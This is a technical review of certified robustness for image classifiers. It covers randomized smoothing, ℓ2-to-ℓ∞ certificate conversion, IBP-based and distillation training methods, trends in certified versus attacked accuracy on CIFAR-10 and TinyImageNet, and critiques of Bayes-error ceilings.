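Randomized smoothing turns any base classifier into a new, smoothed one. The method adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, runs the base classifier on many noisy copies and returns the most common label. Suppose the correct label comes up with probability p, where p is more than ½. The smoothed classifier then returns that label everywhere within an ℓ2 distance of

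certified radius = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved this bound in 2019.

The formula comes from the worst case, the base classifier that is easiest to fool among all those that give the correct label with probability p. Its boundary is flat and lies at a distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the image. Moving the image a distance t straight towards the boundary lowers the probability to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − t/σ), which reaches ½ when the image reaches the boundary.

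With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.98, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.05 and the certified radius is 0.51. With p = 0.90, the radius falls to 0.32. More noise increases the radius for a given p, but it also makes images harder to recognise, which lowers p.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a deep network, so the method estimates a lower limit from random samples, usually allowing a 0.1% chance that the limit is wrong. If all n samples get the correct label, the limit is 0.001^(1/n). A hundred samples give a radius of at most 1.50σ, and 100,000 samples give at most 3.81σ. At 100,000 samples per image, certifying the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 takes a billion passes through the network. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson say that most studies therefore test at most 1,000 images. They also consider even a 0.1% error rate unacceptable where security is critical.

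The base classifier has to work on noisy images. Early methods trained it on noise. A later approach puts a denoiser in front of an ordinary classifier, and Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a pretrained diffusion model for this step. Diffusion models learn to remove Gaussian noise, so neither part needs special robust training. Hu, Leino and colleagues collected certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 and compared them with their own Lipschitz networks:

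| Method | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, trained on noise | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Smoothing, adversarially trained | 74.9% | 63.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| Smoothing, early denoiser (2020) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Smoothing, diffusion denoiser (2022) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Lipschitz network | 69.5% | 52.2% | 41.7% | 35.1% |

At the two smaller radii, the diffusion denoiser improved on the 2020 result by more than 22 points and kept ordinary accuracy at 91.2%. At larger radii, adversarially trained smoothing does better because the heavier noise destroys more of the image the denoiser has to recover.

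Smoothing has its clearest lead over Lipschitz networks on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues certified 71% of images at a radius of 0.5, whereas LipNeXt certifies 41.2% at a smaller radius of 0.14. Some of the difference comes from the pretrained models Carlini and colleagues used, and the smoothing certificate is probabilistic.

### Why ℓ2 certificates shrink under ℓ∞

An ℓ∞ perturbation can move all d pixel values by ε at once. The resulting ℓ2 distance is ε√d, so an ℓ2 certificate with radius R only guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of

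R / √d.

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an ℓ2 ball of radius 0.5 contains an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser therefore certifies 65.5% of images at slightly more than 2/255, about the same as the best certified CNN7 at 2/255. The conversion works reasonably well at small radii, although the smoothing result relies on pretrained models and has a sampling error of about 1.5 points if it comes from 1,000 images.

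To certify an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 on 32 by 32 color images, randomized smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74, because converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ divides the radius by √d, where d is the number of input dimensions. If the base classifier is right on 95% of noisy copies, the noise needs a standard deviation σ of about 1.06, which is more than the whole range from black to white. On 224 by 224 ImageNet images, √d is 388, so an ℓ2 radius of 1 gives an ℓ∞ radius of only 0.66/255.

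Converting an ℓ2 certificate to ℓ∞ can miss a lot of robustness. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a BRONet kept 68.8% accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255, but its certified accuracy at the nearly equivalent ℓ2 radius of 108/255 was 42.5%. At 8/255, attacks reduced its accuracy to 21.0%, well below the roughly 35% that the networks trained for ℓ∞ kept. So at the larger radius, ℓ2 training itself gives too little ℓ∞ robustness, whatever the certificate.

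A better calculation cannot remove the factor of √d from Gaussian smoothing, because the certificate uses only p and so must hold for every base classifier with that p. One such classifier has a flat boundary perpendicular to the direction in which all pixels change equally. An ℓ∞ perturbation of R/√d is enough to reach that boundary.

Changing the noise doesn't help much either. Three papers from 2020 prove limits under different assumptions:

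- Yang, Duan and colleagues assume that the certificate uses only how often each label appears under noise. Such a method can't give useful certified accuracy for ℓ∞ radii above the order of 1/√d when d is large.
- Kumar, Levine and colleagues consider a broad class of noise that is independent and identically distributed across pixels. The largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius again shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.
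- Blum, Dick and colleagues allow any noise distribution but require the guarantee to hold for all base classifiers. For a fixed ℓ∞ radius, the noise on almost every pixel must then grow in proportion to √d.

All three results treat the base classifier as a black box, so they do not rule out a certificate that also uses information about its weights or smoothness. These limits do not apply to SortNet, whose certificate depends on the network's structure.

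### How the gap depends on the norm and the certificate

A fair comparison between norms requires an adversarially trained network at the same radius. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), whose generated images Altstidl and colleagues reused, reported 84.86% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 128/255. The network's accuracy under attack must be at least as high at smaller radii, so this figure can be used to calculate a minimum gap at those radii.

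| Norm, radius | Certificate | Certified accuracy | Gap to adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | SortNet with generated images | 41.78% | 31.9 |
| ℓ2, 36/255 | LipNeXt | 81.7% | at least 3.2 |
| ℓ2, 108/255 | LipNeXt | 55.8% | at least 29.1 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | Smoothing with a diffusion denoiser | 65.5% | at least 19.4 |

The high certified accuracies under ℓ2 thus come largely from the small radius of 36/255. At three times that radius, the gap for Lipschitz networks is about as large as the ℓ∞ gap at 8/255. Smoothing narrows the gap to about 19 points, but it requires many samples and has a small chance of error.

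The undecided share depends heavily on the certificate. On CIFAR-10 it is about one point for SortNet at 8/255 but 16 points for the ℓ2 network of Hu, Leino and colleagues at 108/255. High image dimension hurts smoothing much more under ℓ∞ than under ℓ2.

Every certified method trails the largest adversarially trained networks, and the gap is wide at all but the smallest radius in the table. SortNet is the clearest example, because almost none of its gap comes from missing proofs. Convex relaxations therefore can't be the only cause of the lag. Any certificate that a network must satisfy by design restricts the functions it can learn, and smoothing requires a classifier to recognise images through heavy noise. Both requirements become harder to meet as the radius grows.

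## Is the gap closing?

The gap has narrowed at small radii but not at 8/255. At that radius, the certified accuracy of ReLU networks has risen by about 2.5 points since 2020. The best accuracy under attack rose by more than 16 points before levelling off in 2024.

### Certified and attacked accuracy since 2018

The table gives the best figure published by the end of each year, or so far in 2026. A blank means there is no comparable figure.

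| Benchmark, radius | Measure | 2018 | 2020 | 2022 | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Certified, ReLU | 53.89% | 60.5% | 62.84% | 64.41% | 65.08% |
| | Certified, Lipschitz | | | 56.94% | 56.94% | 56.94% |
| | Attacked, CNN7 only | | | | 72.41% | 73.62% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Certified, ReLU | at least 20.27% | 33.38% | 35.13% | 35.44% | 35.84% |
| | Certified, Lipschitz | | | 40.39% | 41.78% | 41.78% |
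| | Attacked, any network | 44.04% | 57.14% | 66.10% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Certified, ReLU | | | 20.46% | 27.73% | 30.67% |
| | Certified, Lipschitz | | | 18.18% | 18.18% | 18.18% |
| | Attacked, CNN7 only | | | | | 34.17% |

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) gives the earliest figure at 2/255 and dates it to 2017. The 20.27% at 8/255 is from Xiao and colleagues' small network, and other methods from that year may have done better. The figures for accuracy under attack at 8/255 include networks trained on synthetic images but exclude those trained on extra photographs, one of which had reached 59.53% by 2019.

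At 8/255, the best accuracy under attack exceeded the best certified accuracy of a ReLU network by about 24 points in 2020, 31 in 2022 and 38 in 2024, and the gap is still 38 points. The gap to the best certified Lipschitz network grew from 26 points in 2022 to 32 in 2024. Accuracy under attack improved with much larger networks and hundreds of millions of synthetic images, while certified ReLU networks kept using CNN7 and the original 50,000 images.

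The trend looks different if empirical robustness is also measured on a CNN7. PGD training dates from 2017, so the accuracy it now reaches on this network is a reasonable baseline for earlier years too. Compared with the CNN7 that has the highest accuracy under attack, the gap at 2/255 fell from about 20 points in 2018 to 13 in 2020 and 8.5 in 2026. The gap on TinyImageNet fell from 14 points in 2022 to 3.5, but the gap at 8/255 fell only from 9 points in 2020 to 7.

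Nobody keeps a leaderboard for large networks at 2/255. The leading RobustBench model scores 73.71% at 8/255, so it should score at least that at 2/255, and it can't score higher than the 93.68% it gets on unaltered images. The gap at 2/255 could therefore be from 9 to 29 points when measured against the best network of any size.

The certified figures also reflect changes other than better training losses. The 2020 results used other architectures, and CNN7 with batch normalisation became standard only after 2021. On TinyImageNet, most of the recent progress came from tuning. The mixed loss MTL-IBP had a certified accuracy of 26.09% when it appeared in 2023, 27.73% after a grid search in 2024 and 30.67% after a broader search in 2026, all on CNN7. The latest gain for Lipschitz networks at 8/255 came from training on generated images.

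Even the small rise for ReLU networks at 8/255 is doubtful. Shi and colleagues had reached 34.97% certified accuracy with plain IBP by 2021. In a 2024 appendix experiment that the table omits, Altstidl and colleagues trained MTL-IBP for twice the usual time and certified 35.95%, slightly more than the 2026 record.

### Learning from an adversarially trained teacher

The newest certified training methods use distillation, training a CNN7 student to imitate an adversarially trained CNN7 teacher. In CC-Dist, by De Palma, the student copies the teacher's features, which are the values of the neurons just before the final layer. In AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, it copies the teacher's output probabilities.

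In CC-Dist, let t be the teacher's value for one feature on the unaltered image. Let s be the student's value on an adversarial example, and let [l, u] be the student's IBP interval. The method computes

low = (1 − α)s + αl and high = (1 − α)s + αu,

and penalises the larger of (low − t)² and (high − t)². Suppose t is 2, s is 1.5 and the interval is [0.5, 3]. With α = 0.5, low is 1 and high is 2.25, so the penalty is 1. With α = 0.01, both values are close to 1.5 and the penalty is about 0.26. A large α thus makes the student narrow its interval around the teacher's feature, while a small α mainly makes it match the feature under attack. CC-Dist adds these penalties to CC-IBP, a relative of MTL-IBP that mixes logit differences instead of losses.

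AD-CERT keeps the teacher out of the interval bounds and changes only the adversarial half of the mixed loss:

AD-CERT loss = (1 − α) · KL(teacher on the image, student on the adversarial example) + α · IBP loss.

The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the teacher gives "cat" 70% and "dog" 20%, the student matches that ratio when its cat logit leads its dog logit by ln(0.7/0.2), or about 1.25. Ordinary adversarial training has no such target, because its loss keeps falling as the lead grows. Melis and colleagues suggest that a finite target makes the loss smoother.

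Both methods work only if the student is trained on adversarial examples. Melis and colleagues removed the IBP terms and trained students to match a teacher on unaltered images only. At 8/255, the student's accuracy under attack was 0.52%, compared with 42.48% for the teacher. A student trained to match the teacher's probabilities on adversarial examples reached 41.64%, and one trained to match its features reached 37.49%. At 2/255, both of these students slightly outperformed their teacher.

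The next table shows how many percentage points each method gained over a mixed loss without a teacher. For CC-Dist, the baseline is CC-IBP. For AD-CERT, it is the MTL-IBP results of Mao and colleagues.

| Benchmark, radius | CC-Dist, ordinary | CC-Dist, certified | AD-CERT, ordinary | AD-CERT, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | +1.76 | +0.92 | +0.39 | +0.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | +1.05 | +0.16 | −0.59 | +0.43 |
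| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | +2.55 | +1.16 | +4.09 | +0.46 |
| ImageNet64, 1/255 | +2.21 | +0.56 | | |

The evidence for CC-Dist is stronger because De Palma trained both methods six times in the same set-up. CC-Dist's gains are all larger than the run-to-run variation, except the gain in certified accuracy at 8/255. De Palma also added feature distillation to SABR and MTL-IBP, which raised certified accuracy by 0.8 to 0.9 points at 2/255 but lowered it very slightly at 8/255. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks have fundamental limits at that radius.

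CC-Dist raised accuracy under attack more than certified accuracy on all four benchmarks. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, for example, accuracy under attack rose by 1.59 points and the undecided share grew from 5.5% to 6.2%. Distillation brought the student's robustness closer to the teacher's, but the verifier could prove only part of the improvement.

Melis and colleagues also compared the two methods directly, using the same teacher, software and verifier.

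| Benchmark, radius | AD-CERT, ordinary | AD-CERT, certified | CC-Dist, ordinary | CC-Dist, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 79.21% | 65.20% | 81.04% | 59.80% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 53.49% | 35.60% | 54.32% | 34.55% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.38% | 27.68% | 43.79% | 23.57% |

AD-CERT has higher certified accuracy on every benchmark, by 3.5 points on average, and CC-Dist has higher ordinary accuracy, by 1.7 points. But nearly all the settings were chosen for AD-CERT, and De Palma's own CC-Dist networks were less than a point behind AD-CERT at 2/255. The direct comparison therefore does not show that matching features is inherently weaker.

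### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Kaulen and colleagues compared the methods' Pareto fronts instead of comparing each method at a single setting. A method's Pareto front is the set of its results that no other result from the same method beats on both measures. They included plain IBP, CROWN-IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP, all on CNN7, but neither of the distillation methods.

For each method and benchmark, an automatic search tried 300 combinations of settings, in three runs of 100. The settings included the learning rate, the optimiser, the length of each training phase, the training radius and the weight on interval bounds. Complete verification of every network would have taken too much computation, so the search estimated certified accuracy with fast incomplete verifiers. Kaulen and colleagues then ran α,β-CROWN on the best networks for up to 1,000 seconds per image.

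At 8/255, the fast verifiers ranked the final networks in almost the same order as α,β-CROWN did. At 2/255, the rank correlation for MTL-IBP was only 0.33 (1 means identical order), so the search may have missed some of the best MTL-IBP networks at that radius.

The table compares results from Mao and colleagues' 2024 benchmark with similar or better points that Kaulen and colleagues chose from their own fronts.

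| Benchmark, radius | Method | Ordinary, 2024 | Certified, 2024 | Ordinary, retuned | Certified, retuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 69.18% | 55.99% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP | 67.60% | 57.11% | 76.33% | 60.94% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 80.15% | 64.44% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 79.87% | 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51% | 35.28% | 50.98% | 35.35% |
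| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | CROWN-IBP | 48.25% | 32.59% | 52.47% | 34.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SABR | 52.71% | 35.34% | 56.06% | 34.26% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | MTL-IBP | 54.28% | 35.41% | 54.18% | 35.27% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77% | 19.82% | 32.12% | 21.60% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | CROWN-IBP | 28.44% | 22.14% | 30.82% | 22.20% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | SABR | 30.58% | 20.96% | 42.10% | 27.42% |
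| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP | 35.97% | 27.73% | 39.75% | 30.67% |

The older methods improved considerably. CROWN-IBP gained almost nine points of ordinary accuracy and almost four of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Both IBP and CROWN-IBP did better when training moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the certified one, a step that later work had dropped as unnecessary. They also did better when the ordinary loss kept some weight until the end of training.

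At the small radii, SABR and MTL-IBP still have the best trade-offs. At 8/255, all four methods contribute to the combined front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead where ordinary accuracy is high. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that progress at larger radii has stalled. Their tuned version of IBP, a 2018 method, certifies 35.35% of images. That is within half a point of the 2026 record, and half a point is also the largest standard deviation they saw when retraining networks with different random seeds. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, tuned IBP reached 94.00%, as good as any newer method, and they think IBP-based training has probably hit a barrier there.

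This stall applies to networks trained with interval bounds. SortNet is about six points more accurate at 8/255, and that gain must come from something other than tuning those four methods.

The results also make the gains from distillation harder to judge. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP without a teacher has 2.5 points higher certified accuracy than AD-CERT and almost the same ordinary accuracy. Part of AD-CERT's advantage over the 2024 results may therefore come from a poorly tuned baseline. Distillation might still improve a well-tuned baseline, but nobody has published results for that combination.

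The retuned figures are somewhat optimistic, because Kaulen and colleagues chose the settings on the test images. When they chose them on a random fifth of the CIFAR-10 training images instead, every front was worse at 2/255, and almost every point was worse at 8/255. Holding those images out may have left fewer for training, which could explain some of the drop. Improvements of a few tenths of a point, such as most of those at 8/255 since 2021, are too small to trust when settings are chosen on the test images.

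More verification time would change little. Cutting the limit from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 left the fronts almost unchanged. At 2/255, the total time fell from 1,311 to 208 hours for MTL-IBP and from 1,585 to 227 hours for SABR. Kaulen and colleagues describe the saving as more than tenfold, but these figures work out to six- to sevenfold. TinyImageNet needed a limit of 250 seconds per image. A few more images can still be certified with longer limits, which matters for setting records but rarely changes which settings look best. Kaulen and colleagues recommend training networks that are quick to verify instead of allowing ever more time.

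### A ceiling from uncertain labels

Progress could also slow because no classifier can do much better. Zhang and Sun estimate that no classifier can be robust on more than 67.49% of CIFAR-10 images at 2/255. The best certified accuracy is only 2.4 percentage points below that.

Zhang and Sun start from the Bayes error, the error rate of the best possible classifier. It is above zero when the same input can have more than one correct label, as with a photograph that could show a cat or the back of a dog. A robust classifier must also give every point in an image's perturbation ball the same label. Zhang and Sun represent this requirement by spreading each image's label evenly over its ball, which blurs the classes into one another. They then find the best classifier for the blurred data. They count every input within ε of that classifier's boundary as an error, and add the error that uncertain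 labels still cause elsewhere.

The calculation requires the true distribution of images, which nobody knows. Zhang and Sun estimate it with kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on each sample image and adds up the bumps. With 3,072 values per image and only 50,000 training images, the estimated overlap depends heavily on the width of the bumps. In the training set itself, Yang and colleagues found no differently labelled pair of images closer than 0.212, and balls of radius 2/255 touch only if their centres are within 0.016 of each other.

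Zhang and Sun reply that photographs lose information, so some uncertainty is unavoidable. They note that human annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. But they put the Bayes error of CIFAR-10 at about 5% or less, so most of the estimated 32.5% loss comes from blurring the estimated distribution.

The formula is also not a true upper bound. Suppose 90% of inputs are cats, spread evenly along a line from 0 to 9, and 10% are dogs, spread evenly from 4 to 4.5. Let ε be ¼. After blurring, dogs are more common than cats between 4 and 4.5, so the boundaries lie at those two points. Every input from 3.75 to 4.75 is within ¼ of a boundary. That stretch contains all the dogs and a ninth of the cats, or 20% of the inputs, so the formula gives a ceiling of 80%. But a classifier that always answers "cat" never changes its answer, so it is robustly correct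 on all the cats, which are 90% of the inputs. The formula gives too low a ceiling because it assumes that the classifier draws a boundary around the dogs, even when ignoring them would make it more robust.

Results on CIFAR-10 are also evidence against the ceiling. The leading RobustBench model keeps 73.71% accuracy under attack at 8/255. If the ceiling held, at least 6.2% of the test images would have adversarial examples within 2/255 that were missed by attacks searching a ball four times as wide. Certificates from randomized smoothing give a rougher check. An ℓ2 radius of 0.435 covers every ℓ∞ change of 2/255, and smoothing with a diffusion denoiser certifies 79.3% of images at a radius of 0.25 and 65.5% at 0.5. Linear interpolation gives about 69% at 0.435, which is above the ceiling, but sampling error could explain the difference.

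*How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) extends the argument to a weaker requirement, that the label hold for most points in the ball rather than all of them. The resulting limit is less strict because it corresponds to full robustness in a much smaller ball.

A ceiling on true robust accuracy, even if correct, would apply equally to adversarially trained networks, so it would not by itself create a gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack. Accuracy under attack could exceed the ceiling only if the attacks missed adversarial examples. At 2/255, the best CNN7 accuracy is 73.62% under attack and 65.08% certified. If the ceiling were 67.49%, missed adversarial examples would account for at least 6.1 of the 8.5 points between them, and better certified training could recover at most 2.4.
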